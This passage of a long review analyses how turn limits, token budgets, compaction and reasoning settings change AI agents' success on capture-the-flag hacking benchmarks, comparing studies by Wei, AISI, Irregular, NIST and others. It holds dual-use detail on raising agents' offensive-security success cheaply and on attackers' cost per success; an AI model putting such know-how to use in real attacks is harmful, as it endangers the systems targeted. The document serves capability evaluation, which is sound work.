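The other obstacle was the context window. Wei and colleagues' scaffold had no compaction, so a run ended once its history passed 128,000 tokens. By 30 turns, about 16% of the NYU CTF runs had ended this way. Some runs reached the limit within 10 turns, which requires an average of at least 12,800 tokens per turn, so those agents must have printed some very long output, such as the contents of a large file. Turtayev and colleagues had also found that about a tenth of the outputs in their tests were too long for the model's context window. They cut every output to 3,500 characters, which Wei and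 colleagues' scaffold did not do.

The biggest increase was in replies that the scaffold could not parse because they broke the required format. These account for 31% of failures on NYU CTF at 30 turns and 39% on Cybench. Wei and colleagues think that an overly long history makes the model more likely to stop following the format. A better scaffold could prevent some of these failures, for instance by trimming old output.

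### Where the gain of over 40% came from

The study's best-known result is that an attacker with only 8 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, costing less than $36, can improve the agent's success on InterCode-CTF by more than 40%. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a short summary for a general audience, Wei reports this gain just before listing five methods, including allowing more turns, so a reader could easily credit the gain to the extra turns.

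The best of the five methods had the model revise its own opening prompt after each failed run. This raised the success rate by 40% in relative terms, from 0.58 for a single run at N = 20 to about 0.81. The other methods included plain repetition, training the model on its own successful runs, and having it redesign its scaffold.

Adding turns alone helped much less. In the counts above, going from 20 turns to 30 added 3 points, a relative gain of about 6%. Wei and colleagues also raised the turn limit, N, as high as 80 and found no improvement beyond 40. Reaching 40 turns took 2.53 GPU-hours, so an attacker who could only lengthen the run would have had no use for the remaining budget, more than two-thirds of the total.

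Starting again could by itself produce most of the gain of over 40%. With N at 20, the share of challenges solved at least once rose as follows.

| Runs per challenge (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 58.1% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 78.8% | 80.6% |

After ten rounds, prompt revision reached 81.4%, ahead by less than a third of one challenge. Its lead was larger after five rounds, at 77.8% against 75.4%. Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt revision searches more efficiently, but the difference after ten attempts is too small to matter. Both results count a success in any of several runs, while the baseline counts only one run, so the 40% partly reflects having more than one try.

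A second run also seems to be a better use of tokens than a longer run. At 1,000 new tokens per turn, two full runs of 20 turns use 420,000 total tokens and one run of 30 turns uses 465,000. The two short runs solved 68% of the challenges between them, and the longer run solved 58%. Starting again clears the long history and gives the agent a chance to avoid the mistake that left it stuck. Longer runs also use up a compute budget quickly. Eight GPU-hours allowed up to 33 runs per challenge at 20 turns but only 5 at 50. Part of that difference arises because Wei and colleagues skipped challenges that the agent had already solved, so later runs used less compute.

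### Is the curve log-linear?

Going from 10 turns to 30 is only 1.58 doublings, and very different curves look alike over such a short range. At 30 turns, the InterCode-CTF success rate would have been 59.1% if it had kept rising by 6.9 points per doubling (a log-linear trend), or 61.9% if it had kept rising by the same amount per turn. The measured rate was 58.1%, which is closer to the log-linear prediction, but a curve about to level off at 60% would fit equally well.

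Chance could account for these differences. The runs at each limit were separate. On NYU CTF, an average of 13.4 runs overflowed with a limit of 10 turns and 8.3 with a limit of 20, and that number could not have fallen if the longer runs had been continuations of the shorter ones. If each average covers ten runs, the standard error of the difference between two limits on InterCode-CTF could be as large as 3.7 points. The study also gives two estimates for the same agent at 20 turns, 55% in the comparison of turn limits and 58% in the baseline for the computing budget. That gap is as large as the gain from 20 turns to 30.

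The runs with up to 80 turns are more informative. Wei and colleagues found no gain between 40 and 80 turns, whereas a log-linear curve with the initial slope would have risen another 7 points. This is fairly good evidence that this agent plateaus on these challenges. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because the scaffold did not compact the context and a growing share of runs had already ended in overflow or unreadable replies by turn 30.

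Results from one model also don't generalize to the others. In the 2023 SQL tests, the same nine extra turns raised GPT-4's success rate by 65 points and StarChat's by less than one. The budgets were also small by later standards. At 1,000 new tokens per turn, even 80 turns use only about 3.2 million total tokens, while AISI later allowed 50 million.

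## OpenAI's o1 and earlier chat models at up to 100 steps

The plateau at 40 turns came from one chat model in a scaffold that let its history overflow. The American and British AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) ran a longer test that included reasoning models. They tested a version of OpenAI's o1 shortly before its release in December 2024. The American institute gave o1 and four reference models ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges, or 400 runs per model. A run failed if the agent generated 100 messages without submitting the flag. Each message contained one tool call, so the limit was 100 turns.

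A month earlier, the institutes had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, in the same way. NIST (2024), the US standards agency that housed the American institute, published the results. Both reports plot the single-run success rate against the number of messages, using retrospective caps. These are the results at 100 messages.

| Model | Type | Single run, November test | Single run, December test | At least one of ten runs, December test |
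|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | reasoning | not tested | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | chat | 26.5% | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | chat | 25.3% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 25.8% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | chat | 19.0% | 21.0% | 27.5% |

US AISI and UK AISI's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, reports that o1 solved 45% of the challenges and the best reference model solved 35%. Those are the ten-run figures. In single runs, o1's lead was about half as large, at 4.7 percentage points.

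### The shape of o1's curve

o1's curve was steeper than the others towards the end, but it was not higher throughout. With few messages, o1 did no better than the best reference model. It then kept solving challenges after the other models' curves had begun to flatten. Both reports give exact rates only at 100 messages and show the lower limits as curves, so the printed numbers don't yield a gain per doubling for o1.

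In the November report, cutting the limit to 15 messages significantly lowered every model's success rate, but cutting it from 100 to 50 lowered the upgraded Sonnet's by less than 1%. If that means percentage points, at most three of its 400 runs succeeded after message 50. The plots' linear axis doesn't fully explain this flattening, because going from 50 to 100 messages doubles the limit. Running to 100 messages probably took about four times as many tokens as running to 50, because the full history was sent again at each turn.

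The original Cybench results, with a limit of 15 turns, give a rough idea of success rates at the low end. In the November results, with a limit of 100 messages, o1-preview scored about 16 points higher, GPT-4o 6.5 and the June version of Sonnet 8. The scaffolds were too different for a fair comparison, so o1-preview's larger gain isn't good evidence that reasoning models benefit more from extra turns. The Cybench agent remembered only its last three turns and ran once per challenge, while the American institute's agent had other tools and a full history. The institute had also fixed bugs in some of the challenges.

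The December test compared the models more fairly. In that test, o1-preview was among the models whose success rates flattened earlier than o1's, and it scored below the upgraded Sonnet. If reasoning training alone kept success rates rising with more steps, o1-preview should have shown the same pattern as o1.

### Where o1's lead came from

Three cryptography challenges account for most of o1's lead. o1 solved Permuted in all ten runs, Partial Tenacity in three and noisy-crc in one, while the other models solved none of them. The first human team to solve Permuted took 42 minutes. The three challenges contribute 3.5 percentage points of o1's 4.7-point lead, 2.5 of them from Permuted alone. They may also explain the late rise in o1's curve, if o1 needed many messages to solve them. Long reasoning may well help with cryptography challenges, since they often depend on a mathematical insight,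 but one or two challenges are weak evidence for a general claim about slopes.

Changes unrelated to reasoning moved the scores by similar amounts. The same upgraded Sonnet model scored 26.5% in November and 29.8% in December on the same challenges. On one easy challenge, skilift, it went from four solves in ten runs to seven. The printed averages are also slightly unreliable. For o1-preview, the solves on eleven challenges in the December table are enough to produce an average of 26.0% across all 40, which is higher than the stated 25.8%.

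The British institute, by contrast, measured higher success rates for the upgraded Sonnet than for o1 on the two easiest levels, but considered the differences to be within the margin of error. It tested the models on 47 other challenges, 32 of them private, with ten attempts at each. On the easiest level, which it calls "technical non-expert", Sonnet solved 90% and o1 79%. On the next level, Sonnet solved 46% and o1 36%. The institute did not plot success against steps.

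### How the axis can change the verdict

US AISI and UK AISI gave every model the same number of attempts and messages and mostly did not control for cost. This favours models that do more work in each message. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it issues a command, but this counts as only one turn when success is plotted against turns.

In an invented example, each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and the reasoning model also writes 5,000 reasoning tokens per turn. After 20 turns, the chat model has solved 20% of the challenges and the reasoning model 24%. Both gain five percentage points with each doubling of turns, so the reasoning model stays four points ahead when the two are compared at the same number of turns.

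When the models are compared by tokens, the result depends on whether the scaffold keeps old reasoning in the history. The chat model uses 210,000 total tokens in 20 turns. The table shows how many tokens the reasoning model uses in 20 turns and how well the chat model would do with that many.

| Old reasoning | Reasoning model's total tokens | Reasoning model's success | Chat model's turns for the same tokens | Chat model's success |
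|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped after each turn | 310,000 | 24% | 24 | 21.4% |
| Kept and sent again | 1.26 million | 24% | 50 | 26.6% |

For the same runs, which model is ahead depends on whether the scaffold keeps old reasoning. If the scaffold drops old reasoning, the reasoning model still leads, by 2.6 points instead of 4, but if the scaffold keeps it, the chat model leads by 2.6 points.

The slopes change much less. When the scaffold keeps the reasoning, the reasoning model uses six times as many tokens as the chat model at every turn. On a logarithmic axis, this constant factor shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope, so both models gain about 2.5 points per doubling of tokens. When the scaffold drops the reasoning, the reasoning model gains about 2.9 points per doubling between 20 and 40 turns, because the re-read history makes up a growing share of its tokens.

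o1's lead at 100 messages could therefore shrink or disappear if success rates were plotted against tokens instead of messages. Its late rise would probably still appear, unless o1 reasoned for much longer in later turns than in earlier ones.

Public token counts don't show how many more tokens o1-type models used than earlier chat models. Zhang and colleagues list 146,000 output tokens for o1-preview across its guided runs on the 40 Cybench challenges, about half of GPT-4o's 292,000. The o1-preview count probably leaves out hidden reasoning, since it averages under 4,000 tokens per challenge and the model often could not finish a single reply within 2,000.

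Extra reasoning can also change the number of turns. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tested agents at higher reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model reason for longer. On τ²-bench, a test of tool-using assistants, the agents wrote more tokens in nearly the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, they also took more turns. A plot against turns would therefore show none of the added effort on τ²-bench and only part of it on SWE-bench Verified.

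### The length of one reply

A limit on the length of each reply is different from a token budget for the whole run. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, an agent could still write 409,600 tokens over 100 turns, and rereading the history would add millions more. A run budget of 5 million tokens would still allow a single reply of 30,000 tokens.

A limit on reply length has an effect only if replies reach it. In the November test, NIST allowed at least 4,096 tokens per step, and the models almost always finished before the limit. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a reasoning limit of either 4,000 or 32,000 tokens per request. The eightfold difference barely changed the median turn, which used 387 reasoning tokens under the lower limit and 420 under the higher one.

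Tight token limits can hurt a reasoning model's performance. In one experiment in *CT0*, a small model had to answer 84 questions by querying security logs, with a limit of 256 output tokens per request without reasoning and 1,536 with it. With reasoning, it gave a valid final answer to only 34 questions, compared with 68 without, probably because it often ran out of tokens first. Yet it got 30 right with reasoning and 26 without, so reasoning seemed to help when the model had enough tokens to finish. On a harder version with the security alerts removed, it gave only 8 valid answers with reasoning and got 5 right, compared with 10 right without.

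### The CTFTiny experiment

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) ran their agent, D-CIPHER, on CTF challenges with limits of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens per reply. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. D-CIPHER has a planner that assigns work to other copies of the model. The challenges came from CTFTiny, a set of 50 they selected from the larger NYU collection to give a mix of difficulties, based on how many of 12 earlier agent set-ups had solved each one.

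According to the main text, both models did best with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply. Claude solved 38 challenges at that limit and fewer at the other two, while GPT-4.1 solved 20 at 4,096 and only 10 at 8,192. Shao and colleagues suggest that longer replies overwhelm the model's attention or become too wordy. They varied how much the model could write in one reply, not how much it could read, although they describe the result as a finding about context windows.

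The appendix of the extended version, *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), contradicts the main text. Its success rates for each challenge category convert to these totals out of 50.

| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 28 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 20 | 18 |

In this table, Claude's score keeps rising up to the highest limit, and GPT-4.1's score of 10 is at the lowest limit instead of the highest. One of the two accounts must be mislabeled. Both accounts show that 2,048 tokens was too few for Claude, but the claim that 8,192 is too many is unreliable.

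Other tables in the appendix make the differences look even less reliable. With the default settings, including the 4,096-token reply limit, Claude solved 38 challenges in the baseline results, 33 in the tests of other settings and 28 in the test of reply limits. If these were separate runs, chance alone changed the score by as much as doubling the limit did, and if they were the same run, at least two of the numbers are wrong. The experiment also did not compare scores at different numbers of turns or total tokens, so it shows nothing about run budgets.

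### Separating reasoning from everything else

o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than how much they reason. Newer models have usually had more training in coding and tool use, which helps an agent at any budget. A model with a larger context window can retain more of a long run, so its success rate may keep rising over more steps whether or not it reasons. The early version of o1 also made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, and the institutes changed their prompts and added ways to recover from errors. The mistakes would have lowered o1's score and the fixes would have raised it, so it is unclear whether the net effect was positive or negative.

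The chat models also did some reasoning. NIST describes most of the models in the November test as writing a short chain of thought before each action, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning.

Later tests have similar problems. AISI's March 2026 comparison of older and newer models and its later comparison of slopes across successive reasoning models both involve models that differ in much more than reasoning. *Beyond Success Rate* ran some models at high reasoning effort and others at different settings, so differences between their scores partly reflect the settings.

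Comparing different models can give the opposite result from changing the effort setting within one model. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Models that used more reasoning tokens tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.70). Yet raising the effort setting from low to high improved five of the ten models, made no clear difference to four and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and hit the step limit in 92% of its failed runs.

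The cleanest test is therefore to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ran this test on Cybench, with one run per challenge and a limit of 30 messages, or about 15 turns. *CT0* ran it on Cybench challenges split into 171 smaller questions, with five steps per question. *CyberGym* (2025) compared minimal and high reasoning in GPT-5 on 300 tasks with a limit of 100 steps. Its tasks require the agent to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, so they are not CTF challenges.

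| Test | Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 5% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5% | 17.5% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 22.5% |
| *CT0* | alias3-max | 56.1% | 56.7% |
| | Mistral Large 4 | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| *CyberGym* | GPT-5 | 7.7% | 22.0% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B a lot and the other models little or not at all. GPT-5's gain is the most convincing because it comes from 300 tasks. Qwen3-32B's gain is five challenges out of 40, and Claude's is one. In *CT0*, alias3-max answered only one more question with reasoning but completed 17 full challenges instead of 13, so the effect may be larger than the main score indicates.

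The set of tasks a model solves can also change even when the net gain is small. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on TerminalBench. Every model failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest, though some of these reversals may be due to chance.

All three tests that compared models with reasoning on and off used the same step limit for both, so the reasoning versions could use more tokens. *CyberGym* also allowed them more output. The gains might shrink or reverse at equal token budgets. Each test reports the comparison at only one step limit, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes success rates rise faster as the limit increases.

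No published CTF experiment appears to have switched reasoning on and off in one model and compared the results across several budgets. This comparison might not require new runs. If evaluators kept their logs from both conditions, they could count only the successes reached within a given number of turns, then do the same for total tokens. The 100-step runs in *CyberGym* would cover the widest range, although they are not CTFs.

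## The AISI and Irregular test with 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns

In March 2026, AISI published results from a test it ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models. The test was much longer than the earlier ones with chat models and o1. Each organisation ran frontier models from November 2025 or earlier on a subset of its own private challenges. AISI stopped its runs at 50 million total tokens, and Irregular stopped at 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

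Private challenges make late gains easier to interpret, because models are less likely to remember the flags from training and submit them early. Irregular keeps its challenges private and avoids overlap with public sets to limit memorisation, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*.

### Gains at large budgets

Success rates in AISI's test followed the log-linear rule overall, but newer models kept gaining at large budgets, while older models gained less. AISI concluded that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Given the cap of 50 million tokens, this implies a usual budget of 1 to 5 million, which is consistent with AISI's earlier standard of 2.5 million. AISI later reported that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens, so the test did not reach the models' limits.

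According to AISI, larger budgets had rarely helped before November 2025, because models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long runs. The chat model that Wei and colleagues tested fits this description, since it stopped improving after 40 turns. But a comparison of two groups of models can't show whether the change was sudden. AISI's later analysis of ten models gives a more detailed timeline.

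The log-linear rule implies straight lines, so it can't hold for every model if the older models' curves flatten and the newer models' curves don't. It may describe only the average. For example, if an older model gains 6, 4 and 2 points over three successive doublings and a newer one gains 4, 6 and 8, the average gain is 5 points each time, although neither curve is straight. AISI states the rule for its success rates in general and gives no slope for individual models.

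AISI used the example of a model that goes from 5% to 30% to illustrate how a larger budget could change a risk assessment. The slope of 5.4 points per doubling in that example is not a measurement.

AISI found a similar pattern in simulated network attacks, which are longer than CTF challenges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. By contrast, when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, from 16 to 30 million tokens, the average success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

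### Challenges solved only after 10 million tokens

Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let agents solve about an additional 8% of AISI's tasks. That increase is 2.32 doublings, so each doubling added an average of about 3.4 percentage points to the success rate. If AISI used the same 71 challenges as in its later analysis, 8% is about six challenges, and one more or fewer would change that percentage by 1.4 points.

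This figure counts tasks that agents solved at least once, so it doesn't measure the rise in the average success rate. If a model makes five runs at each challenge and solves each of the late challenges in only one run, they add 1.6 points to its average, or 0.7 points per doubling. If it solves them in all five, they add the full 8 points. The average can also rise by more than 8 points, because it includes late successes on challenges that another run solved early, which the 8% leaves out.

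The share of late-only tasks also depends on the number of runs. If each run has a 5% chance of solving a challenge within 10 million tokens and a 20% chance within 50 million, the chance that five runs solve it, but only after 10 million tokens, is about 45%. With 50 runs, such as five from each of ten equally capable models, that chance falls to 8% because at least one run will probably succeed early. AISI does not specify whether its figure covers one model or all of them together.

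The late solves still matter when testing whether a model can solve a challenge at all, because AISI would have recorded those challenges as unsolved with a cap of 10 million tokens. AISI therefore recommends budgets of tens of millions of tokens per run for difficult tasks, with several runs per task.

### Cost per success

Single runs at these budgets are affordable, but repeating them across many challenges is expensive. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to as much as $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few of the hardest. At $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 per model.

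Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which divides the total cost of all runs by the number of successful ones. This is the same as

cost per success = average cost per run / success rate.

The measure includes failed runs because an attacker who keeps trying has to pay for them too. If a run costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $100 on average, which many attackers could afford.

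AISI and Irregular both calculated cost per success at different budgets for subsets of difficult challenges, and both found that it fell at first and then rose. The invented example below shows why, assuming 100 runs at one hard challenge and a price of $0.20 per million tokens. One run succeeds at 5 million tokens, 4 at 10 million, 10 at 20 million, 10 at 50 million and 3 at 100 million.

| Cap (tokens) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
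|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 million | 5 | $199 | $40 | $25 |
| 20 million | 15 | $389 | $26 | $19 |
| 50 million | 25 | $899 | $36 | $51 |
| 100 million | 28 | $1,649 | $59 | $250 |

At a very low cap, nearly every run stops before it can succeed, so the evaluator pays for 100 runs and gets one flag. Raising the cap lets promising runs finish. At higher caps, most of the extra money goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or face a problem the model can't solve. The average cost per success starts to rise once an additional success costs more than the average so far. This happens between 20 and 50 million tokens, where each additional success costs $51, compared with the previous average of $26.

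An evaluator can find the low point by making a few long runs and replaying their logs at smaller caps. AISI suggests using the cap at that point to get a good estimate of capability without overspending. But that cap can be well below the one needed to see what a model can do. In the table, stopping at 20 million tokens would miss 13 of the 28 successes.

When challenges vary in difficulty, the number of tokens used per success can be lowest at an even smaller cap. If AISI's illustrative model followed an exactly log-linear curve, it would begin to solve challenges at about 1 million tokens. Tokens per success would be lowest at a cap of about 3 million, where the model would solve only 8% of challenges and use about 36 million tokens per success. At the 50-million cap, where it solves 30%, it would use about 129 million per success. The low cap looks efficient because nearly all its successes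 are on easy challenges. Tokens per success is therefore a more useful measure for a single challenge, or for several of similar difficulty.

Real estimates can rest on very few successes. Irregular gives these figures for a leading model on two of its challenges.

| Challenge | Turn limit | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
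| Misused cryptographic scheme | 100 | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 1,000 | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the result, capping each run at $7.15 would have produced the same success for at most $172 instead of $965. But one success is a poor basis for choosing a cap, since the next might cost $30. With only one success in 24 runs, the true success rate could also be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, so the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

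The best cap also depends on the attacker. Cost per success is a suitable measure for an attacker who can try many targets and doesn't mind failing. An attacker with one well-defended target may get only a few attempts before the defenders notice, so the success rate of each run matters more than its cost. When no run succeeds, cost per success is undefined, and Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before they gave up.

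### Better models or better scaffolds

AISI acknowledges that it can't separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's. It also made too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and more runs could move the plateaus. Irregular lists no separate report on its turn-based curves among its publications up to December 2025, so AISI's short account may be the only public source for them.

Compaction probably made most of the late solves possible. Without it, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn would fill a 200,000-token window after about 20 million total tokens and could not use the remaining 30 million. Older models also had compaction but gained less from the larger budget, which AISI takes as evidence that the ability to use a long run depends on the model.

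That inference is reasonable, although the same scaffold may suit some models better than others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) describes the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. This training may help a model write better summaries and use them better, in which case its larger gains would come from both the model and the scaffold.

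OpenAI credits compaction for much of that model's improvement on CTFs. OpenAI allowed the model up to ten context windows, ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. According to the commentary *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, the model scored 76%, up from 50% for GPT-5-Codex. But OpenAI did not report the model's score without compaction, so it is unclear how much compaction contributed.

Irregular tested the same model without making full use of compaction and found it no better than the older GPT-5. Both solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. A month later, Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex with automatic compaction, a limit of 1,000 turns and a very high reasoning setting. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives the results.

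| Irregular's challenge category | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 37% | 79% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 41% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 43% | 49% |

Success roughly doubled in two categories, even though the December test left out the easy challenges. OpenAI's own tests suggest the newer model was not twice as capable, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9 of 11 simulated network attacks and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. The longer runs, compaction and extra reasoning may therefore explain much of the increase on Irregular's challenges. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI counted an attack as passed if any of 16 runs succeeded, which can hide large differences in reliability.

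Two other groups tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction on tasks other than CTFs and saw little benefit. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, did not find that the model did significantly better with compaction than with METR's usual scaffold. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, used compaction to repeat the task set-ups in which at least one run had exceeded 100,000 tokens. The results improved slightly overall, but some got worse. Neither result rules out a large benefit in runs of tens of millions of tokens.

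AISI cites as background a rise in success on Irregular's hard challenges, from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. The same uncertainty affects this result. Irregular averaged the results of the best models available at each date and changed its scaffolds during the period. It attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

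### Experiments on how agents handle their history

The best way to measure the scaffold's contribution would be to run one model on the same challenges and change only how the scaffold handles the history, but there seems to be no published CTF experiment of this kind at large budgets. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares several CTF agents and concludes that better context management helps, but that the remaining gap increasingly reflects the models' reasoning. However, these agents also differ in other ways. EnIGMA, for example, both shortens long outputs and adds special tools for interactive programs, so its results can't isolate the effect of either change.

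*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a long history can harm an agent even before the context window is full. It tested three 2024-era models on 50 short hacking instructions, each preceded by old tool output and session logs that filled between 10% and 90% of the context window. Accuracy began to fall when this text filled more than about 40% of the window. In 42% of the failures at these higher levels, the model ignored relevant information from earlier in the context, and in 31% it invented tool output. The models are old, and each task was a single instruction, so the 40% threshold may not apply to newer agents on full challenges.

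The agent in *APT-Agent* (2026) keeps a compact log of its commands in order, instead of a prose summary of its history. The scaffold gives the model the part of the log for the current stage of the attack. *APT-Agent* reports that storing full transcripts added noise and used too many tokens.

The most careful test of compaction with recent models was done outside security. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used one scaffold and varied the threshold at which compaction started from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest setting, and about twice or less at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every setting. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about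 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. These scores come from only three papers with two runs each.

Salle and colleagues also compared five ways of compacting the history, and none beat an ordinary summary by the model itself. Deleting the model's old reasoning before it wrote the summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. A scaffold that works well for one model can therefore lower another's score, which complicates AISI's comparison of models with the same type of scaffold. If AISI compacted at 130,000 tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues did in their main experiment, it compacted even earlier than the setting at which GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell.

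Compaction may do more harm on CTFs than in these tests. An agent that writes software or reproduces a paper saves most of its progress in files, which it can reread if a summary leaves something out. Information that exists only in the history is easier to lose. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, the average summary omitted about one of the task's three rules against cheating after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. A CTF agent's list of failed exploits may also exist only in its history. If the summary omits those exploits, the agent may retry them all, and the curve will flatten even though the model could have found the flag.

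## Ten models on the same 71 challenges

The March 2026 test compared models only as two groups, older and newer. Three months later, McFadyen and colleagues put ten models in order of release and drew a success curve for each. The oldest is OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the newest is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Nearly all are reasoning models, so the results show how successive reasoning models differ, but not how they compare with chat models.

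Each model attempted each of the 71 challenges five times, with compaction and a cap of 50 million total tokens per run. The software reported whether the agent had captured the flag but gave no hints about partial progress. An agent that submitted a decoy flag could therefore keep searching, whereas the one-answer rule in the original Cybench test would have ended the run. This probably makes the curves rise more at large budgets, because some runs that would have failed early can still succeed. Every CTF run had this feedback, so its effect can't be measured from these data.

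McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed these runs, which AISI had collected for earlier evaluations. They say the protocol was very similar to that of their main experiment, but they did not rerun all ten models under identical conditions. Any changes to the set-up during the year could explain part of a trend across models.

### Higher and steeper curves

McFadyen and colleagues describe each curve with three numbers. Final success is the success rate at 50 million tokens. The onset is the smallest budget at which the success rate exceeds 5%, meaning at least 18 of a model's 355 runs succeed. The slope after onset is the average gain in success rate per tenfold increase in tokens, from the onset to the point where the curve flattens, or to the cap if it never does.

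They then measure how closely each number follows release date using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the models two at a time. A pair is in order if the newer model has the higher value, and reversed if it has the lower one. Tau is the number of pairs in order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Ten models form 45 pairs. The published values are consistent with two models sharing a release date, which would leave 44 pairs to count and change the divisor to √(44 × 45), or about 44.5.

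| Measure | Tau | Newer model higher | Newer model lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 0.944 | 43 pairs | 1 pair |
| Slope after onset | 0.944 | 43 pairs | 1 pair |
| Budget at onset | −0.360 | 14 pairs | 30 pairs |

Final success follows release date almost perfectly. A tau this high would occur about five times in a million if the models were in random order. The onset result is much weaker, because chance would produce a tau at least that far from zero about one time in six. Newer models may start to succeed at smaller budgets, but ten models are too few to be confident of this.

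Tau measures only order, so it can't show how large the improvements were. If each model solved one more run than the model before it, tau would be 1, but the gain over the year would be only 2.5 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues show the CTF success rates only as curves, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

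The slope result largely repeats the result for final success. None of the ten curves flattened by the researchers' definition, so each slope runs all the way to the cap:

slope = (final success − 5) / log10(50 million / onset).

If two models both reach 5% at 1 million tokens, and one ends at 40% and the other at 60%, their slopes are about 21 and 32 points per tenfold increase in tokens. With the same starting point, the model that finishes higher has the steeper slope. An earlier start lowers the slope. If the model that ends at 60% had reached 5% at 200,000 tokens, its slope would be only 23. Newer models often started earlier but still had steeper slopes, so their gains in final success were large enough to outweigh the earlier start.

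This average slope doesn't show where in the range the gains occurred. One model could reach 60% by 5 million tokens and improve little afterwards, while another improved steadily to the same final score. If both had the same onset, they would have the same slope, even though only the second gained much from the last 45 million tokens.

### How much the curves were still rising

All ten curves passed the test for continued growth at the cap, but a model needs only two solves between 25 and 50 million tokens to pass, and both can come from the same challenge. All ten models could therefore pass with a total of 20 such solves in 3,550 runs, or 0.56%. A single model that gained 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens, as in AISI's illustration of the log-linear rule, would have about 19 solves in that range.

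The fact that all ten models passed is more informative than any single model's pass. Suppose late solves are independent and every model has the same expected number of them.

| Expected late solves per model | Chance that all ten models pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a million |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 2.7 | 6% |
| 5 | 66% |

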